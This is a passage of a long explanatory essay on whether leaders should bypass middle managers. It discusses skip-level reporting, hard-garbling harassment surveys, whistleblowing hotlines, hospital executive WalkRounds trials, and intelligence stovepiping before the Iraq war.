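But Kassing heard only the employees' side, and few people would write on a questionnaire that they wanted the boss's job. He also found that some employees felt they had to stress how unethical the boss's conduct was, or exaggerate the problem, to justify going around the boss. A strict rule may therefore make the reports that do get through less accurate, because people who expect a leader to disapprove of the bypass will want their complaint to sound serious enough to justify it.

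*Leapfrogging at Work*, a study of 131 support staff at a university, gives a less flattering picture. It looked at employees who try to impress their boss's boss with their competence or likability. The strongest predictors among the characteristics studied were the quality of the employee's relationship with the boss and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people for personal gain. Kassing's respondents had grievances and these employees were promoting themselves, so the two results are compatible. A leader who invites skip-level contact should expect to hear from both kinds of employee, and they may tell her very similar things about the manager.

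### From listening past a manager to giving orders past him

The case for the chain of command is stronger for orders than for information. Fayol held that an employee should receive orders from only one superior. According to HRM Guide, a website on personnel management, he regarded dual command as one of the worst sins of management because it makes subordinates hesitate and sets managers against each other. If the director tells a nurse to discharge patients before noon and the ward manager tells her to wait for the test results, she can obey only one. Two accounts of a problem don't force that choice, because she can pass on both.

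A leader who means only to listen can give an order without noticing. Suppose she asks an engineer what is holding up his project, he mentions a missing part, and she says, "Why don't you use the other supplier?" She may mean it as a question, but because she is the most powerful person in the building, he will probably hear an instruction and change supplier that afternoon. His manager, who dropped that supplier last year because its parts cracked, finds out when the parts arrive.

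Abel complained mainly about orders of this kind. By the 1970s, communications equipment let officials in Washington speak directly to forces in the field, and they often did. President Gerald Ford directed warning shots by a circling aircraft during the *Mayaguez* crisis of 1975, after Cambodian forces had seized an American merchant ship. On another occasion Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, used a microphone in the Pentagon to steer a Navy boat in the harbour at Beirut, without knowing what a sailor there would have known. A junior officer who knew the harbour shouted from the back of the room, "You can't do that!" The course would have taken the boat into shallow water at low tide.

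Abel thought that habitual interference also harms the officers whom leaders bypass. Officers who expect Washington to make the critical decisions get little practice at making them, and in Abel's view bypassing steps in the chain "strips the bypassed officers of their command altogether". During the American attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran in 1980, too few helicopters remained fit to continue from Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert. The commander there had the authority to call off the mission and clear criteria for doing so, but he still felt obliged to ask for permission.

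His evidence is selective. He credits the successes in Libya, Grenada and Panama to restraint at the top, but American forces heavily outmatched their opponents in all three. He accepts that some decisions belong at the top, such as using weapons of mass destruction or being the first to use force against a country with which the United States is at peace. A leader who finds people in immediate danger should also tell them to stop, whoever their manager is.

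Abel recommends that commanders keep their superiors especially well informed, because a superior who can follow events closely will be less tempted to take over. Metcalf believed this had worked in Grenada. But the American commanders who circled above a single company in Vietnam could also follow events closely, and they interfered constantly. More information seems to calm a leader who worries about being uninformed, but it gives a leader who likes to take charge more to give orders about. If a leader likes to take charge, it helps to agree beforehand that she will send any resulting order through the manager, even when the information bypassed him, unless the complaint is about him or somebody is in danger.

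## Do people tell the truth when their boss is bypassed?

A skip-level channel takes the immediate boss out of the conversation but puts the employee in front of someone with more power. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), Detert and Treviño interviewed 89 people at several levels of a multinational high-tech company. They chose two manufacturing units and two research units because the four had given very different answers to a company-wide survey's questions about speaking up. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

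### How a distant leader causes silence

Detert and Treviño found that senior leaders influence employees both directly and indirectly. The direct influence comes when a leader's job brings her together with people far below her. Suppose a vice president attends a project review and cuts off an engineer who says a test has failed. If she asks the same team about problems at a skip-level meeting a month later, they will probably mention only trivial ones.

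She can also silence people she has never met. The story of the project review will spread to other teams, and a middle manager who is afraid of her may tell his staff to keep bad news out of their slides. Even employees who aren't afraid of her may decide that asking for a repair is a waste of time if they have asked for the same one three years running and heard nothing.

The levels of leadership that mattered most differed between the four units. Detert and Treviño suggest that this depends on who has the power to resolve the main uncertainties in a unit's work. In a research unit, that might be whoever decides which projects continue. They also attribute silence partly to deep-seated attitudes about authority, so employees may keep quiet around a new and friendly leader even if she has done nothing to discourage them from speaking.

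We can't tell from interviews at one company how common any of this is elsewhere. The comparison with immediate bosses is also weaker than it sounds. An employee has one immediate boss but as many as four leaders between two and five levels up, so employees probably mentioned any one of those leaders much less often than the boss. Some may also find it easier to blame a distant vice president than a boss they see every day. It would take an experiment to show whether the same people would have spoken up if it had been safer.

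### Hard garbling

Economists have tried to make speaking up safer with a survey method called hard garbling, in which a computer randomly changes some "no" answers to "yes" but never changes a "yes". If a supervisor finds a complaint beside a worker's name in the records, the worker can say that she answered "no" and the computer changed it.

Management can still work out how many workers complained. If a share t of workers say "yes" and the computer changes a share g of the "no" answers, the recorded share of "yes" answers is t + (1 − t)g. Rearranging this gives

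t = (recorded share − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose that 1,000 workers take the survey, g is 20 percent, and 50 of them say "yes". The computer changes 190 of the 950 "no" answers to "yes", so the records show 240 complaints, or 24 percent. Someone who knows only that figure and g can calculate that (0.24 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.05, or 5 percent, really complained. But only about one in five of the recorded complaints is real, and the records don't show which. The formula also recovers only what workers said, so if some harassed workers were still too afraid to say "yes", the true rate of harassment is higher than 5 percent.

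Random changes make the estimate less precise. If the computer decided separately whether to record each answer as an automatic complaint, chance would typically move the estimate in this example by about 1.5 percentage points, which is a lot when the rate is 5 percent. Fixing the number of automatic complaints beforehand, at exactly 200 of the 1,000 records, reduces the typical error to about 0.35 points. But it protects workers slightly less, because a supervisor who knows that exactly two of every ten records are automatic and sees three complaints among ten can tell that at least one of his workers complained.

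In an older method, which Warner proposed in 1965, respondents garble their own answers. Each might secretly roll a die, say "yes" on a one or a two regardless of the truth, and answer honestly otherwise. But frightened people often ignore the die and say "no", and if enough of them do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Under hard garbling, respondents can't undo one another's protection this way, but they have to trust whoever runs the computer.

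### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested hard garbling at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 employees. Its senior managers wanted to hear directly from workers about how supervisors treated them. Outside working hours, interviewers from a university institute phoned 2,245 workers from two of the company's plants. About four in five of these workers were women, while more than nine in ten managers were men.

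The interviewers read out three lists of actions, covering threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment. For each list, the worker said whether her line supervisor had done any of the actions to her against her will in the past year, but not which. The economists randomly assigned some workers to answer directly and others to answer with 20 percent garbling, which the interviewer explained first.

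| Type of harassment | Share reporting it under direct questions | Increase with garbling | Increase relative to direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |

The first two relative increases are based on very few people. About 400 workers in the comparison group answered direct questions, so 1.5 and 1.8 percent of them is six or seven workers. If a few workers had answered differently, the 290 percent increase could have been 200 or 500 percent. The increases in percentage points are a better guide, and all three are too large to attribute to chance.

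The company's own reporting channels would have shown far less harassment. Boudreau and colleagues asked workers who reported harassment under direct questions whether they had also reported it inside the factory. The researchers calculate from these answers that the company would have known about physical harassment of 1 percent of workers and threats against 3.7 percent, compared with estimates of 5.7 percent and 13.5 percent from garbled answers.

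The economists also tried two other ways to make workers feel safer. With some workers, interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build rapport. Others did not have to name their supervisor or production team. Neither change raised reporting significantly, though there were signs that both helped when combined with garbling. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), by the same economists, suggests that building rapport may have backfired with men because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out the supervisor's name may not have reassured workers much either, since the interviewers had got the workers' phone numbers from the company's personnel department.

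In this experiment, a warm manner did much less to get people to talk than giving them a way to deny having complained. That is rather discouraging for a leader who hopes to build rapport in skip-level meetings. But the rapport came from a stranger during one telephone call, and a leader who visits the same people for years might do better.

### Whether the extra complaints were true

The experiment shows that more workers said "yes", and Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody did so falsely. They defend this assumption by citing the stigma of complaining, especially about sexual harassment. When garment workers were surveyed in their communities in an earlier study, 20 percent said they had witnessed physical harassment but only 1 percent said they had experienced it, which also suggests that many victims keep quiet. The gap seems too large to be explained only by several people witnessing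 the same incident.

The increase has other possible explanations. Interviewers told the workers in the garbling group that the system made it safe to report a problem, and some may have responded to that reassurance without understanding the part about the computer. Others may have misunderstood the procedure and said "yes" by mistake. Garbling could also protect a worker who lied because of a grudge, just as it could protect a victim who told the truth.

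A larger trial should help separate these explanations. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to survey 5,377 workers in three to five factories, with security assurances as similar as possible in every group. The researchers will also ask about fatal accidents at the factory, which they can check against newspaper reports. If garbling leads workers to report deaths that never happened, it probably produces false reports of harassment too.

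The trial compares garbling rates of 1 percent and 20 percent. In the example with 1,000 workers, a 1 percent rate would leave about 60 recorded complaints, of which roughly five in six would be real. Those records would be much more useful to management than at 20 percent, but would protect workers much less. If workers report just as often at the lower rate, any excuse may be enough for them, or they may not understand the odds. According to the plan, garbling had already raised reports in a separate community survey and in a pilot.

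Boudreau (2026) and her colleagues last updated the trial's registry entry in January. It lists an end date of March 31, 2026 and contains no results. When Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues (2025) presented the original paper in Sydney in August 2025, it had the same figures and had not appeared in a journal.

### What management can do with garbled answers

Garbled answers are good for measuring how widespread a problem is. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of production teams at the Bangladeshi company had at least one worker who reported threats, 40 percent had at least one who reported sexual harassment, and 25 percent had at least one who reported physical harassment. The company could hardly dismiss the supervisors of most of its teams, so it would have to consider better training or closer monitoring. If the complaints had come from only a few teams, it could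 have investigated those supervisors and dismissed the guilty ones.

Management cannot use a single recorded complaint as evidence against a supervisor, because the computer may have produced it. In the VoxDev article, the economists suggest responses that would do little harm to an innocent supervisor, such as sending him to a training seminar, reviewing his work more thoroughly that year, or moving the worker to another team. Firing him would require a separate investigation. A worker who needs help immediately therefore needs another channel, one where her complaint will be believed.

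Supervisors also have to understand the garbling, because one who doesn't may punish every worker whose record shows a complaint, including those who said "no".

Boudreau and colleagues also conclude that victims tend to be isolated. They estimate that only 17 percent of teams with at least one worker who reported threats had a second worker who did. The figure was 14 percent for physical harassment and 8 percent for sexual harassment. They warn that a company that waits for two complaints before investigating would miss most cases.

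The warning is sensible, but the victims may be less alone than these figures suggest. The estimates are based on about seven workers per team, while the teams averaged about 53 eligible workers. Suppose a supervisor has harassed four people in a team of 53, and seven randomly chosen members take the survey. If the survey reaches at least one of the four, the chance that it reaches another is only 18 percent. A company that receives one credible complaint should therefore ask the rest of the team before concluding that nobody else has anything to report.

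### Hotlines and lawsuits

Unlike a survey that puts the same question to every worker, a hotline receives reports only from people who decide to call. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million hotline reports to more than 1,000 American public companies, using data from 2004 to 2017. More than half were about personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment. Only 0.7 percent were about accounting, the subject for which the law required companies to set up these channels.

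A busy hotline might mean that a company has many problems, or that its managers hear about problems early enough to deal with them. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more hotline reports went on to have fewer major lawsuits and lower government fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes an earlier draft of their study. In that draft, an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, a fairly typical difference between companies, was associated with 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9 percent less in settlements the following year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9 percent and 20.4 percent.

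This is reasonable evidence that an increase in reports isn't always bad news. If reports simply tracked misconduct, we would expect companies with more reports to have had more lawsuits.

But it doesn't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. The draft also reports that the companies that used their hotlines most were older and more profitable, while those with weaker corporate governance used theirs less. A company that treats its employees decently may get more reports because they trust it, and fewer lawsuits because they have less to sue about. Stubben and Welch adjusted for differences they could measure, but it is hard to measure how decently a company treats its employees. Isolating the effect of hotlines would require promoting them at randomly chosen companies and comparing those companies with the rest.

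The data also came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems and benefits from the finding. There is no sign that NAVEX influenced the analysis, but it did not let the two researchers see what people had written or whom they had accused. The researchers therefore could not judge for themselves whether any report was true. Other researchers would need NAVEX's permission to check the results.

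Welch goes further in a magazine article, *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* (2020), writing that a more active hotline is a sign that employees trust the company to address their concerns. That is plausible for many companies. But employees may also call a hotline because they have given up on their managers, and a count of calls doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

### Tips about fraud

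Organizations depend heavily on people who are willing to report fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, followed by internal audits with 15 percent and management reviews with 13 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so their tips alone exposed nearly a quarter of the frauds, well more than internal audits did.

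Some of these tips didn't bypass anyone. Many people told someone in person instead of using a hotline or another formal channel, and 32 percent of them went first to their direct supervisor. Bad news can evidently move up the chain of command when the supervisor isn't the one stealing.

The frauds that tips exposed had still run for a median of twelve months, the same as those that internal auditors found. The figures don't show whether colleagues noticed late or noticed early and kept quiet. The sample isn't random, and it leaves out every fraud that nobody discovered. Although tips exposed 43 percent of the known frauds, most employees who knew about a fraud may have said nothing.

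### How often reports prove true

Only 14 percent of the tips in ACFE's cases were anonymous, but anonymous reports are much more common on hotlines. The law firm Littler cites a 2025 figure from NAVEX of about 52 percent for the United States. Safecall (2026), another company that sells reporting lines, puts the share among its clients' reports at 56 percent. ACFE counts only tips that exposed a fraud, including those people gave in person, while the vendors count complaints of every kind, so the difference doesn't mean that most anonymous reports are false.

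A better measure is the substantiation rate, the share of reports that the company's own investigation confirms. It varies widely by subject. In NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary*, companies confirmed 83 percent of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property and 56 percent of those about global trade. They confirmed only 18 percent of retaliation reports in 2024, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, which also draws on NAVEX's data.

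These rates depend on how easy a claim is to prove as well as on whether it is true. An investigator can inspect a leaking gas pipe, but to confirm retaliation he has to show why a manager gave someone a bad review, and the company that pays him may prefer an innocent explanation. The other 82 percent of people who reported retaliation were therefore not necessarily wrong or lying.

Comparisons between anonymous and named reports have the same problem. Investigators often can't ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, so they would probably confirm fewer anonymous reports even if both kinds were equally truthful. Employees with strong evidence may also be more willing to give their names.

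In NAVEX's older data, Welch found that companies were 47.7 percent more likely to confirm second-hand reports than first-hand ones. If they confirmed 30 of every 100 first-hand reports, for example, they would confirm about 44 of every 100 second-hand ones. Compliance officers told him that people reporting on someone else's behalf have usually checked the story first, and that first-hand complaints are more often frivolous or personal. They also thought many victims with valid complaints stay silent because they fear retaliation more than witnesses do. Boudreau and colleagues, however, think witnesses run the same risk as victims and may have less to gain. Both views could be right if witnesses speak up less often but are more careful when they do.

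Hotline statistics are least informative about the workplaces where people are most afraid. *Whistleblowing* (2026), a summary for corporate lawyers, reports that NAVEX's customers received a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, the highest figure so far. But Morrison (2026) notes in *Benchmarking* that NAVEX includes only customers that received at least ten reports that year. A company with 1,000 employees and three reports would be left out, even if fear explained the low number.

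## Does a problem get fixed once a leader has seen it?

*The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) describes a randomized trial of senior managers' visits in American hospitals. Nurses' ratings of their hospital's progress fell slightly compared with ratings at hospitals without the programme, although Tucker and Singer had expected the visits to help.

### The hospital trial

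Tucker and Singer drew 92 hospitals at random for a survey on patient safety. They then drew 24 of these for an 18-month programme of visits starting in January 2005, and used the other 68 as controls. They drew the 24 instead of asking for volunteers, which matters because hospitals that volunteer for such a programme probably have managers who already believe in it.

The programme dealt with one work area at a time, such as an emergency department or a surgical ward. Four senior managers, including the chief executive and the head of nursing, were each supposed to spend thirty minutes to two hours there, watching different people or processes. They also held a forum where staff talked about what made the area safe or unsafe. They then met with the area's manager and some of the staff to go through the problems, decide what to do and assign responsibility. The cycle took about three months.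 Senior managers therefore heard from staff directly, but the area's manager still helped choose and solve the problems.

Staff raised 1,245 problems. On one ward, they were keeping protective equipment on patients' bedside tables, so the hospital bought carts for it. Insurers would not pay for blood sugar meters for the ward's newly diagnosed diabetics, so patients bought different models, and the nurses had to learn each one before they could teach anyone to use it. The hospital got a supplier to donate meters.

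Before and after the programme, nurses rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with four statements, including "Overall, the level of patient safety at this facility is improving." The average rating in the 56 work areas with the programme fell by 0.17 points relative to 138 similar areas in the control hospitals. The standard error was 0.08, so the data are compatible with a relative drop of anywhere from almost zero to about a third of a point.

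### How much the result shows

The unadjusted difference was smaller, at about 0.09. Ratings slipped from 3.78 to 3.69 in the areas with visits and stayed at 3.8 in the control areas. The difference grew to 0.17 when Tucker and Singer adjusted for factors such as the hospital's size and finances and whether the area had started with a very low rating. These adjustments are reasonable, but an effect that nearly doubles because of them is less secure than one that is clear from the averages.

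The trial also measured nurses' opinions rather than injuries to patients, because the hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents. Tucker and Singer later analyzed publicly available clinical figures and found no significant relationship. Nurses' opinions are still useful evidence, since other research has linked them to death and readmission rates. But a nurse who has just attended a forum about her ward's problems may rate the ward lower because she knows more about them, even if it is no more dangerous than before.

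Only 52 percent of the staff surveyed replied before the programme and 39 percent after it. Four of the 24 hospitals in the programme dropped out: one closed, one was bought by another company, and two lost many senior managers. Twenty of the 68 control hospitals did not complete the second survey. The hospitals that left had started with similar ratings to those that stayed, but they may have changed differently afterwards. For example, if control hospitals in trouble were less likely to repeat the survey, the remaining controls would look too good, which would make the visits seem more harmful than they were.

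All this makes it hard to be confident that visits do harm, but there is much stronger evidence that the programme did not produce the general improvement its designers hoped for. Weak implementation doesn't seem to explain this, since 91 percent of the work areas had at least one visit, although only half had a forum.

### What went with better results

The average hides large differences between work areas. Tucker and Singer describe the five that improved most and the five that declined most, including these four:

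| Work area | Problem | Response | Nurses' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or surgical ward | Medication room too small for two nurses | Moved medication preparation to a larger room | 3.6 to 4.7 |
| Emergency department | Leaking roof, too few blood pressure machines | Fixed the roof, provided machines, hired staff | 4.0 to 5.0 |
| Emergency department | Slow laboratory and X-ray results | Spent the forum scoring priorities; listed no solutions | 4.4 to 3.0 |
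| Emergency department | Police bringing in dangerous patients at night, with two staff on duty | Talked to the police; security cameras and panic buttons | 4.3 to 2.0 |

The first three examples fit the idea that staff respond to action. The fourth fits less well, because that hospital did respond to a serious problem and its rating fell the furthest. Its safety officer said staff became more aware of problems and then resented seeing no solutions, which a committee had to approve first. These examples also come from the extremes of a noisy measure. After the programme, the survey averaged fewer than five nurses per work area, so one or two unhappy people could change a rating a lot.

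For a more systematic comparison, Tucker and Singer used 24 work areas in eight hospitals where staff had rated each problem's severity, on a scale up to 10, and its likelihood, on a scale up to 3. Tucker and Singer multiplied the two ratings to get the problem's value. The equipment on the bedside tables scored 5 and the missing blood sugar meters scored 20. Staff also marked a problem as easy if they could solve it within 30 days.

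Ratings improved more in areas where a larger share of the solved problems were easy. The 2013 manuscript reports a gain of 1.0 point for an increase of one standard deviation, or 27 percentage points, in that share. This appears to be a mistake, because the coefficient of 1.00 applies to a change from no easy problems to only easy ones. An increase of 27 percentage points corresponds to a gain of about 0.27 points. Ratings also improved more where senior managers were responsible for getting a larger share of the problems solved, and the same correction applies. The manuscript reports a gain of 0.79 points for an increase of 23 percentage points, but its coefficient implies about 0.18.

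Solving the most valuable problems made no detectable difference. However, the areas had solved 88 percent of their top-scoring problems on average, which left little variation to analyse. The choice of outcome may also have favoured easy problems, because nurses notice a new equipment cart within days but may never know that the hospital prevented a death that would have happened once in five years.

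Tucker and Singer suggest that solving easy problems helped because it led to more action, and that practice on small problems prepares a hospital for larger ones. They also point out that major accidents usually result from several small faults coinciding. But they did not assign areas at random to solve easy problems, so well-run areas may have been better at finding quick solutions.

Their own figures also support the explanation less than one would expect. The share of problems that an area acted on had almost no correlation with the change in its rating (0.08). When ten outside nurses judged how effective the solutions were, areas with better solutions did not improve significantly more either. The first measure is crude, since one emergency department recorded "educate staff" as its solution to nine problems. Action probably matters to staff, but this trial doesn't establish that it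 caused the differences in ratings.

### Other studies of leaders' visits

Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, had already run a smaller randomized trial in a teaching hospital in Texas. They assigned 11 clinical units to receive visits and 12 to carry on as usual. An executive visited each of the 11 units three times, about once every four weeks, to ask staff what might harm the next patient. Afterwards, nurses' scores for their unit's attitude to safety were almost the same in both groups, at 78.3 out of 100 in the units with visits and 77.9 in the others.

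The hospital had by then acted on eight of the twelve main themes staff had raised, including badly maintained beds and the misuse of oxygen tanks. The remaining four included delays and confusion in moving patients from the emergency department to intensive care. Acting on most of the problems within a few months was evidently not enough to change the average nurse's opinion.

Thomas and colleagues nonetheless concluded that visits help the nurses who take part. These nurses gave a score of 81.0, compared with 74.9 from control-unit nurses who had not taken part in any visit. But the researchers had not assigned individual nurses at random. The executives came only during the day, so most night nurses missed them, and some day nurses were too busy or chose not to attend. Nurses who already thought well of the hospital may have been more willing to meet an executive.

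Most of the favourable evidence comes from hospitals that chose to introduce visits. Singer and Tucker (2014), in *The evolving literature on safety WalkRounds*, reviewed 43 studies of such visits, and 33 reported benefits. Most described one or a few hospitals. In one radiology department, the average time between serious safety events doubled after the visits began. This measure is closer to patients' concerns than a survey score, but the department may have made other improvements at the same time. The review also includes a German case in which managers used visits to control staff, and staff became cynical about the visits.

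The evidence on these visits can also leave out hospitals that abandon them. In Frankel, Grillo and Pittman (2008), *Revealing and resolving patient safety defects*, seven hospitals tried to introduce the visits, but only two carried the programme through. Attitudes to safety improved in those two. A leader deciding whether to start needs to know about the other five, because she can't be sure her own hospital will carry the programme through.

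Tucker and Singer cite two less favourable comparisons. At one veterans' hospital, attitudes to safety worsened in the two units with visits but improved or stayed the same in two units without them. A group of English hospitals that included visits in a wider safety programme improved no more than control hospitals on a variety of measures. Four units are too few to support a firm conclusion, and in the English hospitals the effect of the visits is hard to separate from that of the rest of the programme.

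*Motivating through Managing by Walking Around* (Casas-Arce, Martínez-Jerez and Moran, 2019) reports a much better result from a randomized experiment in a Latin American bank. The timing of a senior manager's visits to 79 branches was random, except that nearby branches were grouped into one trip. Sales rose by about 10 percent after a visit and stayed higher for at least a month. The sales figures came from the bank's records, so the result does not depend on employees' opinions.

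The bank's manager visited branches to encourage employees rather than to collect problems. He walked around, chatted with them and, after closing time, told them how important their work was. According to *Manager visits heighten workers' motivation, productivity* (2024), a Cornell University news release, branches that were already doing well gained more than weaker ones, which would have benefited more from teaching or closer monitoring. Sales also began to rise when branches heard that he was coming, before he could have fixed anything. The branches were competing for sales prizes at the time, so employees could respond to his encouragement immediately by selling more, whereas a nurse who needs a larger medication room can't get one by working harder.

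### Telling staff what happened

More recently, Sexton, Adair and colleagues (2017) studied whether leaders report back after a visit in *Providing feedback following Leadership WalkRounds is associated with better patient safety culture*, using 16,797 survey responses from 829 work settings in 31 hospitals. About a third of respondents had taken part in a visit, and about a quarter had taken part and received feedback. Settings where more people reported feedback had noticeably better scores for safety and teamwork, and less burnout.

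The survey was done at a single point in time, and the hospitals had not introduced feedback at random. The same people reported whether they had received feedback and supplied the scores, and someone who likes her manager may remember his follow-up email better. Sexton and colleagues acknowledge that feedback might be a result of a good workplace rather than a cause of one. Singer (2018), in *Successfully implementing Safety WalkRounds*, agrees that feedback may just be a sign of well-run visits. A hospital that can tell its nurses what became of their suggestions must have tracked them, made someone responsible for each and done some of the work, most of which would be missing if a hospital only added the email.

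A newer study has a similar weakness. *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* reports higher scores in nine areas of safety culture at a Saudi hospital in 2025 than in 2023. The hospital ran another initiative during the same period, and the study does not isolate the effect of the visits. It also does not show that fewer patients came to harm.

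### Finding problems faster than solving them

Asking people about their problems gives them reason to expect a response. A nurse who has worked around a broken lift for years may hardly think about it any more. If the chief executive asks her about it, writes it down and does nothing, she learns that the chief executive knows about it and has chosen to leave it broken. Singer writes that nothing is worse for morale than making suggestions in earnest and then feeling ignored.

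Senior managers can easily raise more expectations than they can meet. In the average work area in Tucker and Singer's trial, staff and managers identified 19 problems and acted on 11. At that rate, a hospital that covered four areas would leave 32 of 76 problems unaddressed. If it did this every three months with the same results, it would have 128 unaddressed problems after a year. Later rounds would probably turn up fewer new problems, but the backlog would still grow whenever staff raised more than the hospital could handle.

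A few hours of visits can produce a list of problems that takes months to work through. The trial's scale allowed 90 days for a problem that involved several departments and six months for one that needed a new process or a large budget. Other hospitals have had similar backlogs. A programme in Hamilton, Ontario, included in Singer and Tucker's review, identified 1,351 problems in its first year. The hospitals had solved or were working on 64 to 80 percent of them, which left at least 270 that nobody was working on.

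Ranking the problems takes time that managers could spend solving them, and it doesn't console the people whose problems rank low. Tucker and Singer point instead to kaizen, a Japanese method in which managers and workers trained in problem solving fix as many problems as they can within a set period. An andon cord also keeps the list of problems short, because a team leader responds to each pull within seconds. A hospital executive could do something similar by visiting one ward, asking staff which three things most get in the way of their work, and fixing them before moving on to the next ward.

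She will need to stay involved, because ward staff cannot order the pharmacy to deliver earlier or approve their own building work. She can still follow the rule for gemba walks that leaders should leave the solution to the people who do the work. The nurses can decide where the medication room should go, and she can find the money and make the department using the space give it up.

Some problems will remain too expensive or difficult to solve, and the leader then has to decide whether to tell staff so. Saying no honestly and explaining why seems better than staying silent, but the evidence on feedback doesn't show whether it is. Sexton and colleagues asked staff only whether they had heard about risks that the visits had reduced, which is the easiest kind of news to pass on.

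## Can the person at the top judge raw reports? Stovepiping

A hospital executive who hears about a broken lift can go and check it herself, but many other claims are harder for a leader to check. Suppose an engineer tells a company's leader at a skip-level meeting that a competitor is about to copy its main product. She can't look inside the competitor's laboratory, and she may not think to ask whether the engineer heard this from a recruiter who wanted him to change jobs. Intelligence agencies employ analysts to ask such questions. Intelligence officers call it stovepiping when someone sends a raw report past those analysts to the top, because the report goes straight up like smoke in a stovepipe.

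### Two meanings of the word

Officials also use "stovepiping" to describe agencies that don't share information. Each agency sends reports up its own hierarchy, and nobody compares them on the way. At a 2007 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008), Senator Saxby Chambliss gave this as one reason for the faulty prewar intelligence on Iraq. He said that people at the State Department had different information than the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had.

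Agencies that hoard information should share more, perhaps by letting their analysts talk directly, like the foremen on Fayol's gangplank. But sharing reports that nobody has vetted can do harm, because two agencies may each take the other's copy of a rumour as confirmation. A skip-level channel can help a leader get around hoarding, since she hears from several places herself, but it also makes vetting easier to skip.

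### What vetting does

An analyst who vets a report usually begins with its source. Many Western services give each report a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. They grade these separately because a reliable source can repeat a false rumour. A report graded B4 is a doubtful story from a usually reliable source.

The analyst also needs to ask how likely the source would be to tell the same story if it were false. If the source is twice as likely to tell the story when it is true as when it is false, his report doubles the odds that it is true. An exile who wants a foreign army to overthrow his country's ruler might be equally likely to claim that the ruler has secret weapons whether or not the claim is true. In that case his report doesn't change the odds, however detailed it is.

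The analyst then finds out whether several reports share one origin. Suppose a leader thinks a claim is 20 percent likely, or odds of 1 to 4, and then reads four reports that each double the odds. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 4, or 80 percent. If all four come from one source, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 4, or 33 percent. She might reasonably order an operation at 80 percent and wait at 33 percent, but the reports may look the same to her in both cases, because one man's claim can reach her through an embassy, an allied service, a newspaper and a refugee. She won't learn that the reports all began with him unless somebody traces each one back.

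Her aides can mislead her even if every report is honest and independent. Suppose ten sources look into the claim, and each has a 60 percent chance of supporting it if it is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. A supporting report still doubles the odds, while each of the others multiplies them by 4/7 (0.4 divided by 0.7). If four sources support the claim and six do not, the odds come to

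(1/4) × 2⁴ × (4/7)⁶ ≈ 0.14

or a probability of about 12 percent. The claim is now less likely than it was at the start. But if the aides pass up only the four supporting reports, the leader will arrive at 80 percent. Even a false claim would get support from three of the ten sources on average, and aides who want to persuade her can get more supporting reports by asking more sources. She can partly protect herself by asking how many reports there were altogether.

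Analysts also compare rival explanations. We would expect to see a tanker truck outside a chemical plant if the plant made weapons, but also if it kept its own fire engine. The truck is evidence of weapons only if such trucks are more common at plants that make weapons than at plants that don't. People who have already settled on an explanation tend to skip this step.

Finally, the analyst states how confident she is and why. A number helps, because one reader may take "probably" to mean 55 percent and another 90 percent. A middle manager can also easily drop expressions of doubt when shortening a report. That is a good reason for a leader to want the original, which at least shows the doubts its writer included.

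### What Feith's staff did in 2002

The best-known dispute over stovepiping concerns the Pentagon before the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, oversaw several small offices that journalists often confused. *Special Plans and Double Meanings* (Richelson, 2014) uses declassified memos to tell them apart. The most famous was the Office of Special Plans, which handled policy for Iraq and the northern Gulf. Feith set it up in the summer of 2002 and chose a vague name because he expected a fuss if the press learned that the Pentagon had a new Iraq office. The Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group studied links between terrorist groups and their state sponsors, and was down to one member by April 2002. A Policy Support Office had an analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

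The dispute is mostly about a briefing called *Assessing the Relationship between Iraq and al Qaida*. The evaluation group's last member and the analyst on loan prepared it with a special assistant to Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense. The Pentagon's inspector general later confirmed that the Office of Special Plans had no part in it.

Wolfowitz had been asking about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda for months. In January 2002 he complained to Feith that "we don't seem to be making much progress" in gathering intelligence on them. That summer he told the three staff members to take a fresh, critical look at what the intelligence agencies had reported.

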